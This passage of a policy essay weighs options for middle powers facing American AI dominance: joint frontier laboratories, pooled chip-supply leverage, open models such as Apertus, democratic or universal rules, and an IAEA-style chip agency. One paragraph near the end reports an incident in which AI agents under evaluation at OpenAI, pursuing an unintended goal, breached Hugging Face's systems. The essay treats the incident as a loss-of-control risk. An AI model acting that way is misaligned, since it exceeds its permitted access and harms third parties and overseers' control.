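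The most detailed European plan is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*. It proposes a Joint Undertaking, a public-private research body under EU law, instead of a treaty organisation like CERN, because governments take years to set up treaty organisations. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. The table compares the plan with three others.

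| | Abecassis and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | Tan and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Middle powers, with looser roles for research partners | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; partial members later | Any middle power, through a national company or laboratory; about four to begin with | The EU, Canada and Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea may join later |
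| Owner | For the founders to decide | A public body under EU law | A consortium of the national entities | Mostly member governments, which can later sell shares |
| Control | States oversee; appointed leaders run the work | A board of government representatives sets strategy; companies only advise | Company leaders make commercial decisions | Founders run the laboratory; a senior "czar" links it to each government |
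| Funding | Money, compute, data or staff from members | The EU, member governments and companies, then licences and compute rental | Existing national programmes, state investment and purchase commitments | Mainly national treasuries for four years |
| Who may use the model | For the founders to decide; probably licence holders | Everyone at first; vetted firms or supervised users for riskier models | The public, through national versions of a shared model | Member governments and sensitive industries first, then wider markets |
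| What deters exit | Nothing specified | Multi-year funding pledges; penalties for misconduct | Nothing specified | Resources committed in advance; early leavers lose their stake |

Proponents disagree mainly about whether to build a research institute or a company. The Centre for Future Generations would give programme directors wide freedom to take risks, and would consider the institute a success even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. Tan and colleagues think such bodies have the wrong incentives for making a product that people use. They want a single product strategy ("one API, not twenty") and no permanent national quotas for the work.

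They would also start small. A team of ten could spend three months improving existing open models and finding local customers, using about $150,000 of compute. Leicht argues against starting small because a model that trails the frontier won't protect anyone if Washington restricts access to frontier AI, and importing is cheaper if it doesn't. Leicht would absorb useful teams from companies such as Mistral but would not build on the companies themselves, because they have failed to reach the frontier and top researchers would not join a project that continued their work.

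The choice Leicht presents is too stark. A cut-off can be temporary or partial, as it was in June 2026, and a weaker model could then keep hospitals and ministries running. He accepts that trailing models have some uses, such as secure work that doesn't need the best system. Abecassis and colleagues add that even a failed attempt would leave trained people, datasets and infrastructure. But they agree with him that only a competitive model would spare members the choice between dependency and weakness.

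Rules about who can use a jointly built model affect whether states will help pay for it. In a version of the "Airbus for AI" plan in the Dhaka Courier, the joint laboratory trains open-source base models. That would help poorer countries and build trust, but a state could use the models without contributing. A restricted licence would give states a reason to join, but the models would have fewer users.

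None of the four designs has become an institution. A separate effort, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), gathered about 30 researchers and institutional partners in Paris in May 2026 to plan a frontier model built by a consortium, and they produced an initial architecture for the project. Some earlier supporters have changed their minds. A co-author of one "CERN for AI" proposal said in a discussion on the newsletter Silicon Continent that they no longer favour a publicly funded attempt to compete directly at the frontier.

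### If Washington offers one member a better deal

A joint project would threaten American companies' sales and, if it succeeded, American control of the frontier. Washington could undermine the coalition by offering a single member large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse. He also does not expect Britain, Japan or South Korea to join reliably, because they depend on the United States for security.

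One departure makes the next more likely because it raises costs for the states that remain. If k states split a development cost F equally and one leaves, each remaining state's share rises from F/k to F/(k − 1), an increase of 11% in a group of ten and 50% in a group of three. Real shares would be unequal, so Leicht's coalition could probably replace Australia's money but not the EU's. The remaining states would also lose the leaver's other contributions, such as data-centre sites or researchers.

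The timing also favours Washington. Members of a joint project pay from the start, but Leicht expects them to wait about two years for a frontier model even if all goes well. An American offer could bring access to one immediately. A government would have to trust such an offer, though, and Britain's stalled technology deal is a reason for caution.

Leicht's main remedy is for members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably in advance. This could work well for money, because members could pay several years' contributions into a jointly controlled fund and would recover none of it by leaving. Infrastructure and staff are harder to lock in, because a departing government still controls the land and electricity supply of any data centre on its territory, and researchers can resign.

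He would also make governments forfeit their shares in the company if they left early. This penalty is weakest when the project most needs it, before there is a working model, because the shares are then worth little to a government that doubts the project will succeed. Losing them becomes a strong deterrent only once the project is doing well, when fewer members would want to leave anyway.

Withdrawing access to the model has the same weakness, and an American offer would probably include a good substitute. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that members be able to suspend or expel a state that leaks technology or obstructs the work. These rules protect secrets, but expulsion would not deter a government that wants to leave. The Centre's proposed funding pledges, modelled on the seven-year commitments it says CERN's members make, would be more useful if they were legally binding.

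Brookings recommends binding, reciprocal public procurement, in which governments promise to buy from one another's suppliers. For a joint model, this would guarantee early revenue and give companies in each country a reason to lobby against leaving the project. It would also oblige public agencies to use the model while it was still worse than American ones. Governments could limit this problem by agreeing to buy the model only if it met a minimum performance standard, but the guarantee would then be weakest if the project fell behind.

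None of this would help if the United States refused to sell chips to the project. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield," in which members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. He expects Nvidia, which wants both the supplies and the sales, to lobby Washington on the project's behalf. The threat would work only if every important member held firm, including any that Washington tried to buy off. South Korea's memory chips would strengthen it, but he expects South Korea, among others, to stay out. Leicht calls the plan highly risky because members would use up leverage that could otherwise help them secure access to American models.

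Whatever Washington did, voters could also end a government's participation if electricity prices rose or people lost jobs to AI before the project delivered anything. Leicht would set aside about $80 billion of an estimated $500 billion for energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people who lose out. These payments would give voters a reason to keep their government in the project, but each new government would have to defend them in its budget. Leicht doubts that any cabinet would approve the full sum for what it still sees as a speculative bet.

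## The case for pooled leverage and shared open models

Some writers think middle powers can avoid full reliance on Washington without building a $500 billion joint model. These states could bargain together for access to American models, using supplies that American AI companies need as leverage. They could also share open-weight models and public computers good enough for everyday work, so that they would still have weaker AI if they were cut off from American models.

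### Bargaining with chokepoints

In June 2026, soon after the American cut-off, guywj proposed in *The Future's Not Set* a coalition that would pool its chokepoints and use them as leverage in negotiations. The list of assets comes from an article by Judith Dada in *The Economist*: Dutch lithography machines, South Korean high-bandwidth memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise.

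None of these is likely to be enough alone. As guywj concedes, ASML has given Europe almost no leverage in practice, because the United States can retaliate in defence, finance and trade, an advantage strategists call escalation dominance. A coalition would have more to withhold, and Washington would have to punish several allies at once.

The argument for trying bargaining before building a model is that it costs less. Both plans could fail if Washington wins over members one at a time. But the chokepoints already exist, whereas a joint model could fail even if every member stayed and paid. Successful bargaining would save the coalition $500 billion, and if the coalition fell apart, members would find out before spending that money. If bargaining worked for only a few years, the same alliance could then build a model.

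This comparison leaves out the risk that the coalition holds together and Washington still refuses, which is quite likely given the Dutch experience. If the attempt failed, American companies would look for other suppliers, and the coalition might later lack the leverage that Leicht's joint laboratory would need to keep buying American chips.

The assets also differ in how much leverage they provide. Stopping memory shipments would hurt fastest, because making AI chips requires a constant supply of memory. Stopping sales of lithography machines would mainly reduce chip production some years later, and would affect TSMC before any American developer. Canada could cut power to data centres on its own territory and to the American states that import its electricity, while Norway exports its electricity to other European countries. British expertise attracts American companies, but a government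 can't easily stop researchers from changing employers. Even stopping memory shipments would hurt South Korea itself, because American chip designers buy most of its high-bandwidth memory.

Several governments on the list have other commitments. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Germany and Britain have all signed the Pax Silica declaration, and the State Department objects to "duplicative initiatives" in a draft letter. Brookings notes that this wording is broad enough to cover groups unrelated to China. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. The allies' interests do differ, though Colby has an obvious interest in keeping them apart. South Korea, for example, would put both its defence and its main memory customers at risk.

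Brookings wants middle powers to organise but opposes open threats, because it thinks treating supply positions as "instruments of pressure" would invite the confrontation these states hope to avoid. Washington could respond by attaching new conditions to chip sales and cloud contracts, or by bringing security ties into the dispute. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips and making software portable between suppliers, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on both sides. This approach is more like the bargaining plan than it first appears, since dependence restrains Washington only if American officials believe the allies could cut off supplies.

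Forethought suggests other ways to secure access, such as hosting data centres, buying shares in frontier companies once they list, and using American AI so widely that its makers can't afford to lose the customers. However, wide use gives weak protection, because it means a cut-off would also do more harm to the customers, and because the US government, not Anthropic, decided on the cut-off in June 2026.

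### Good-enough models

Open models would limit the damage if bargaining failed to prevent a cut-off. In *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing*, the Tony Blair Institute gives them a larger role. It expects the United States and China to keep dominating frontier development, but thinks other countries can still benefit from how they adapt and use models. It wants these countries to build "open ecosystems" of shared software, data sets, benchmarks and standards.

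Switzerland has gone further and built a public model. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025. EPFL's *Apertus* describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Unlike most open-weight developers, the team published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can inspect and repeat the whole process.

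CSCS contributed over 10 million hours of chip time to Apertus and related research models. The universities' governing board and partners such as Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, added money. If each Swiss chip is roughly equal to an H100, OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 could have supplied the same compute in about six hours.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also interpret images and audio. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents, and a news site in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for contradictions in what politicians have said (CSCS, 2026). These are useful jobs that don't need a frontier model. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

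People outside Switzerland can use Apertus through a public service whose lead maintainer, Joshua Tan, co-wrote the "Airbus for AI" plan. Current AI, an organisation founded at the 2025 Paris AI summit, built a prototype chatbot on Apertus in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Current AI is mobilising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. The full sum would equal about 5% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

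The best open-weight models, however, are Chinese. ORF Middle East thinks they are already good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American proprietary models. Brookings concludes that such models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model.

Besides depending on China for the next version, users have to trust how the current one was trained. Goldman reported in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (2026) that users outside China have complained of biases towards views the Chinese government approves of, on subjects from history to medicine. More training can correct some of these biases, but it is hard to know which remain without the original data. Apertus has an advantage here despite its modest abilities, because its training data is open.

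Brookings proposes that a coalition use Chinese or American open models wherever it can adapt them securely and cheaply. But it says regulators and insurers may reject Chinese systems in power grids, ports and hospitals, whatever the price. A coalition could therefore run Chinese models for routine work and keep a weaker but more transparent one for sensitive tasks. It would need skilled people to test and adapt both, and chips to run them.

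### What companies and governments have signed

Commercial developers can raise more money than a university project. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* values the combined company, with headquarters in both countries, at roughly $20 billion. When the companies announced the deal, it still needed approval from regulators and Aleph Alpha's shareholders. Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets and over a fifth of Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in financing.

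The partners plan to sell customised AI to governments, banks, hospitals and other regulated customers, and to run it on Schwarz's cloud service, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*. Customers would then not need an American cloud. But Goldman notes that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with the leading American developers. Cohere is also likely to keep using American chips, and Nvidia is one of its investors.

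Sacra, a private-company research firm, reports that Cohere completed the first part of a new funding round in October 2026, with the Canadian government among the investors. Cohere is seeking up to C$7 billion but has not disclosed how much it has raised. Public investment may give the government some influence, but a takeover contract binds the shareholders who sign it and does not by itself give Canada or Germany a right to service in a crisis.

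A chokepoint company can also fund a model developer directly. ASML led a $2 billion funding round for the French developer Mistral in September 2025 and agreed to use Mistral's AI in its own products. Customers can sometimes run Mistral's open-weight models offline.

The Canadian and German governments also announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025, with plans for a joint call for research proposals on quantum technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). In February 2026 their digital ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which they hope will bring in other trusted partners. The declaration covers secure computing infrastructure, research, commercial use and training.

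The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) promises "practical results" but names no budget or joint data centre. It mentions work with LawZero, a non-profit laboratory led by Yoshua Bengio, only as an area for future cooperation. The two countries added semiconductors to their industrial partnership in June. Companies may well benefit from these contacts, but the alliance has so far announced no computing capacity that a member could use after a cut-off.

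The EU has a wider network of partners. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps the AI links that EU institutions, member states, companies and research institutes have with twelve countries. The EU has Digital Partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, and a trade and technology council with India. Since December 2025 it has been negotiating an agreement with the United Arab Emirates that would also cover AI. India, the Emirates and Canada have signed the most agreements with individual member states.

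Blablová and colleagues found that foreign capital finances most of Europe's new AI data centres, with the largest share coming from American investors, followed by Japanese and Canadian ones. Nearly every project uses hardware from Nvidia, an American company. Each member state negotiates its own terms with investors, and those terms determine who controls the site. EU members could strengthen their position without building a model by agreeing on minimum terms, so that investors couldn't choose the most lenient country.

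Public computing capacity in the EU is growing slowly. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI Gigafactories, backed by up to €10 billion of EU and national money. It hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. Brookings does not expect the first sites to open until about mid-2028.

### Choosing what to pool

Few of these arrangements would make a country self-sufficient, and many of their supporters don't expect them to. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but they need not depend on the United States or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four options between full sovereignty and dependence.

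| Route | Example | Advice to governments | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | The Netherlands in lithography | Invest in one or two niches, screen foreign takeovers, and trade the speciality for long-term access | The niche loses its importance |
| Align | The United Arab Emirates with the United States | Write access guarantees and conditions for suspension into an agreement | The stronger partner changes its priorities |
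| Share | The EU | Buy compute jointly and adopt common procurement standards | Members don't trust each other or keep to the rules |
| Hedge | Japan | Require products from different suppliers to work together, and reserve money for a switch | High costs, and suspicion from every supplier's government |

A country can combine some of these routes. Specialisation creates the chokepoints that a coalition would pool, and hedging makes a threat to switch suppliers more believable. Full alignment is harder to combine with the others, because a government that has committed to Washington has little left to bargain with.

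Specialisation also takes time and is easy to lose. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. The British government now invests in promising AI companies through a Sovereign AI unit, which has backed Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. Vietnam is focusing on manufacturing and, according to Bennett School (2026), wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years.

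Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty," in which members would share what needs scale, such as major training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and a supermajority would approve large allocations so that no single member could block them. Brookings suggests starting with a few governments and companies around Japan's Noetra project and concentrating on robots and industrial systems for critical services.

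Brookings estimates that a credible effort in physical and industrial AI needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, which could approach the cost of Leicht's joint laboratory. The most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Brookings hopes existing public spending will cover part of the gap. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and half of one percent of that would match all the public money on offer for the Gigafactories.

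Such a coalition also needs an organiser. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) proposes that Britain help, since other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* suggests a British-Canadian partnership on using AI, which allies in Europe and Asia could join later to share costs. Britain has a respected AI Security Institute and strong research, but it was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Other members might reasonably ask what Britain would do if Washington revived the two countries' stalled technology deal.

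### Four possible futures

The value of each strategy depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe four possible worlds based on the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium.

They call the world with fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". In this world, more compute brings dramatic gains, and the leading laboratories stop rivals from using their systems' outputs to train cheaper models. American export controls help keep China behind. The United States then has the means and motive to restrict the best models, especially those with military or hacking abilities. For some middle powers, the best protection may be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

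The table extends this reasoning to the other three worlds and to the strategies discussed so far.

| Strategy | Chokepoint World: fast progress, large premium | Tiered Access: slow progress, large premium | Transform or Die: fast progress, small premium | Adopt for Advantage: slow progress, small premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled chokepoints | Best protection against a cut-off | Better terms from suppliers | Help in securing chips | Help in securing chips |
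| Shared open models | Emergency fallback | Enough for routine work | Nearly as good as the best | Nearly as good as the best |
| Rapid adoption | Pays off if access is secure | Pays off if access is secure | Decisive | Main source of advantage |
| Joint frontier model | Very valuable, but hardest to build | Valuable, and easier to build | Poor value | Poor value |
| Alliance with the United States | Valuable while Washington keeps supplying | Valuable while Washington keeps supplying | Useful mainly for chips | Useful mainly for chips |

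A joint frontier model is worth the money only if the premium stays large, and it is most likely to succeed if progress is slow enough for a newcomer to catch up. If the premium is small, adoption is the better strategy whether progress is fast or slow, because everyone can get similar models and the benefits go to whoever uses them well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

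Chokepoints are useful in all four worlds, since even a free model needs chips. Winter-Levy et al. likewise find them valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. That is a good reason to protect an existing chokepoint, but it is less helpful to a country that has none. Taiwan was already investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and a government that starts now may not reach a comparable position before the next cut-off.

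Open models are a cheaper safeguard, but they lose much of their value if the premium on frontier models grows. Even then, a country that has learned to run and adapt open models can switch more easily between commercial suppliers, which is useful in every case the table covers.

Governments can't just wait to see whether open models keep up with the best closed ones, because the answer may differ by task. A Chinese open model may be nearly as good as the best American one for office work and far behind it for defending a computer network. Governments also have trouble measuring these gaps because, as Segal explains in *The AI Balance of Power*, knowledge of new models' strengths and weaknesses is held mainly by the frontier laboratories. Leicht writes in *The Delhi Gap* that many middle powers distrust these companies' forecasts, partly because the companies charge more for their best models.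 National AI institutes could share the work of testing open and closed models on real tax forms, medical records and attempted cyberattacks. Each government would then know which of its services a cut-off would damage, and could pay to protect those first.

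## The case for common rules, among democracies or with China

A state with reliable access to a frontier model has no say in how the developer trains it, tests it or decides to release it. Supporters of common rules think states can gain that say by setting the same requirements for developers everywhere, so that no developer can escape them by moving. This would constrain the leading developers without the cost of building a rival laboratory, and states that don't control a chokepoint could take part. Some supporters want democracies to write the rules among themselves first, while others think China has to be involved from the start.

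### Starting with democracies

Democracies should find it easier to agree on common rules. Many of them already share intelligence and protect similar rights, and a small group has fewer objections to settle than the 193 members of the UN. Together, they are also too large a market for AI companies to give up. A developer might withdraw a product from one country over an inconvenient rule, but it would be unlikely to leave North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea all at once.

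Democracies also control the supply of advanced chips. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five governments agreed on a rule, they could enforce it far beyond their own borders.

Belfield thinks an international AI regulator would more likely consist of American allies than include China. The United States and China are hostile to each other, Beijing objects to the export controls, and the allies worry about Chinese espionage. The allies could also build on an existing network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) from ten countries and the EU.

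But shared values have not produced shared policies. In 2024, Belfield described frontier AI regulation as government policy in both the United States and the EU. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the US policy was based, while the EU kept its AI Act. A club of democracies would have to settle that disagreement between its two largest markets before it could offer anyone else a common rule.

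Proposals for such a club are older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that twelve "techno-democracies" coordinate their technology policies. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Amodei defended export controls again in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model at low cost.

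The entente would protect the leading developers more than it would restrain them. Its restrictions fall on China, and it encourages the coalition's own companies, including Amodei's, to grow as fast as they can. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also from 2024, is closer to a set of common rules. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and withhold chips from states that stayed out, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. In 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues made the most recent case for a democratic lead, in their plan to spread data centres among allies.

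These proposals all depend on American participation. If the United States excluded its allies from a joint AI project, Belfield writes, they could pool their chipmaking, researchers and cheap electricity in their own project. Belfield considers this a distant second best, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence, but thinks the possibility gives the allies some leverage.

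| Proposal | Role of the United States | What members would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Fontaine's techno-democracies, 2020 | Organiser and largest member | Coordinate technology policy |
| Amodei's entente, 2024 | Leader in practice, because most of the companies are American | Gain a lead over China and share benefits with supporters |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, 2024 | Leader, together with its allies | Regulate at home, share benefits, restrict chips |
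| Belfield's allied project, 2024 | Leader; it consults allies but makes the decisions | Train frontier models together under strict security |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues' compute coalition, 2026 | Leader of a loose network | Spread data centres across democracies |
| Belfield's fallback, 2024 | Party to be balanced | Withhold resources from an American project and pool them |

### Including China

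China has the second-largest group of frontier developers, and rules that leave it out cannot bind them. A club of democracies might slow its own companies down while Chinese ones carried on, and users everywhere could still download Chinese open-weight models. Belfield accepts that putting all the main AI states in one forum could reduce this undercutting.

Supporters of a club can reply that chip controls hold China back even without Beijing's agreement. In 2024 Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate makes the supporters' argument much weaker.

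The early history of nuclear weapons offers another argument for inclusion. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which states would hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But the study also gives reason to doubt the prospects for a universal agreement. It attributes the later success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to both superpowers having become vulnerable and wanting to stop others from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing don't yet share a comparable view of what would make AI dangerous to them both.

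Supporters of universal bodies also say that most states don't want to join a bloc. Pax Silica had 24 signatories in September 2026, and China's new AI organisation has 38 founding members. Even if no state belonged to both, the two groups would cover only about a third of the UN's membership. But a government can stay out without objecting to blocs, and some may be waiting for a better offer.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

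The UN has created two bodies open to every region, neither of which can issue binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a forum to discuss how to respond. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, with 40 experts and with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs.

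Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he compares the UN's AI panel with its climate panel. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions and approve its summaries, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, which get less scientific scrutiny.

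Governments argued about how independent the panel should be. Developing countries wanted a way to guide its administration and more influence over the choice of experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles either, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution and did not settle how the panel would write its own procedures. Supporters of a small club could fairly cite this as an example of what universal negotiation produces.

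Even so, the panel has worked quickly. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, covering subjects from AI science and security to jobs and human rights. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel warned governments they may lose the chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes it as a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society.

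In September the panel published its first brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusions. The agents had a goal their developer did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel found that stopping these agents is no assurance that people can control more capable ones. It also warned that a local failure could spread across national borders. This risk gives states without an AI industry a reason to want a part in making the rules, though the panel can only advise states.

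### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its founding agreement promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres as saying at the July launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table." Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), Brazil.

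The organisation is not yet fully operational. The number of founders had risen from 29 to 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and building skills and capacity in poorer countries. Many members may want this work most, but it does not restrain any developer. The organisation's rules also could not bind American companies, because the United States is not a member, which is the reverse of the democratic club's problem.

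Washington and Beijing, meanwhile, held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected new guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Fortune, 2026). Days later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and to meet again in November, according to statements from both sides in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the November meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

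The alert channel is a modest step. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, on the eve of the November summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Still, unlike Pax Silica and China's organisation, these talks include both leading AI powers, though they leave everyone else out. If the two governments eventually agreed on serious rules, middle powers might get safer AI without having any influence over it.

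### What an inspection agency would inspect

The most ambitious proposals call for inspectors as well as rules, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA sets standards for handling nuclear material safely and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Its inspectors visit power plants and interview staff to check that states follow the standards. The promise of help matters as much as the inspections, because it gives countries without nuclear power a reason to join. Belfield counts 178 member states.

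About a decade later, the NPT strengthened the agency by barring treaty members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to a state without IAEA safeguards. A country that wants to buy reactor fuel therefore has to let inspectors in.

Most proposals for AI treat advanced chips the way nuclear agreements treat uranium. Both are hard to produce and necessary for the dangerous activity, which takes place in large, expensive facilities. Chips are in some ways easier to control. Belfield reports that each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers, far more than many steps in chipmaking have. Only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip, so the controls would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

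An agency could inspect companies and their data centres directly, as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter version in 2023, modelled on the UN's civil aviation agency. It would check whether each country's own regulator was doing its job. A government that didn't want foreign inspectors inside its companies might accept this more easily, but other states would have to trust its regulator's reports.

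### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield would combine these elements in a "Secure Chips Agreement". States that produce advanced chips would export them in large quantities only if an international agency had certified the importing state's domestic AI regulation.

The domestic rules would apply to training runs above a threshold, which Belfield puts at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A developer planning a larger run would have to notify its government in advance, protect the model from theft, report on its data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time governments could demand a risk assessment before training and refuse permission to train or release a model that failed it.

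Suppose the United Arab Emirates wanted chips for a very large data centre. It would pass a law with these requirements, and the agency would check that Emirati regulators enforced it. The exporting states would then approve the sale. If the country later let a company train a model in secret, it would keep the chips it had but could not buy the next generation. Belfield expects this penalty to be effective because chips go out of date so quickly that a developer without new ones soon falls behind.

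The exporters would also have to know where the chips were. A registry could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would look for missing chips. Future chips could verify their own location by responding to a coded signal, since a chip moved to a distant country would take measurably longer to respond.

Belfield also discusses chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new digital certificate. This would be a serious drawback for a middle power worried about a cut-off, because whoever issued the certificates could switch off its data centres.

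The agreement would put much more pressure on importers than on the leading developers. The United States gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan, so the exporters could in principle hold it to the same condition, but Taiwan depends on American protection and would be very unlikely to refuse to supply American companies. Belfield's condition could stop a new country from becoming a "compute haven" with lax rules, but it would not by itself make Washington regulate OpenAI or Anthropic. The agreement would also give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the present export controls do not. However, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept those controls out of its September proposal to Beijing.

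### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often point out that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this, because it gave governments a real case to study. But it happened during an evaluation at OpenAI, a well-known American company. An agency that only tracked chips and training runs would already have known about OpenAI and would not have prevented the breach. The agency would also need to examine how developers contain their agents.

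Another common objection is that software is intangible. Anyone can copy a finished model's file, while enriched uranium is physical and gives off radiation. Belfield accepts this about finished models but not about training, which takes huge numbers of chips and, by 2030, perhaps as much power as a city of a million people. This is a good reply for future models, but it doesn't help with those that developers have already released, and Hatz notes that published model weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would be much less attractive if developers learned to train frontier models with far less compute, or across many small sites.

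Inspection could be an obstacle to agreement. Soviet objections to on-site visits held up arms control for years, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. AI laboratories have similar secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors could check a random selection of chips for tampering without seeing what the chips compute. Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear verification Hatz reviews, thinks governments could manage the problem if they focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

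Critics also call the IAEA weak at enforcement. Belfield answers that it is remarkably successful by most assessments, and its near-universal membership is some evidence of that. Its pace is a bigger worry, because its model agreement on inspections came some thirteen years after its founding, whereas Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one or two years. Belfield proposes to save time by building on the existing safety institutes, but still thinks the full system may take decades.

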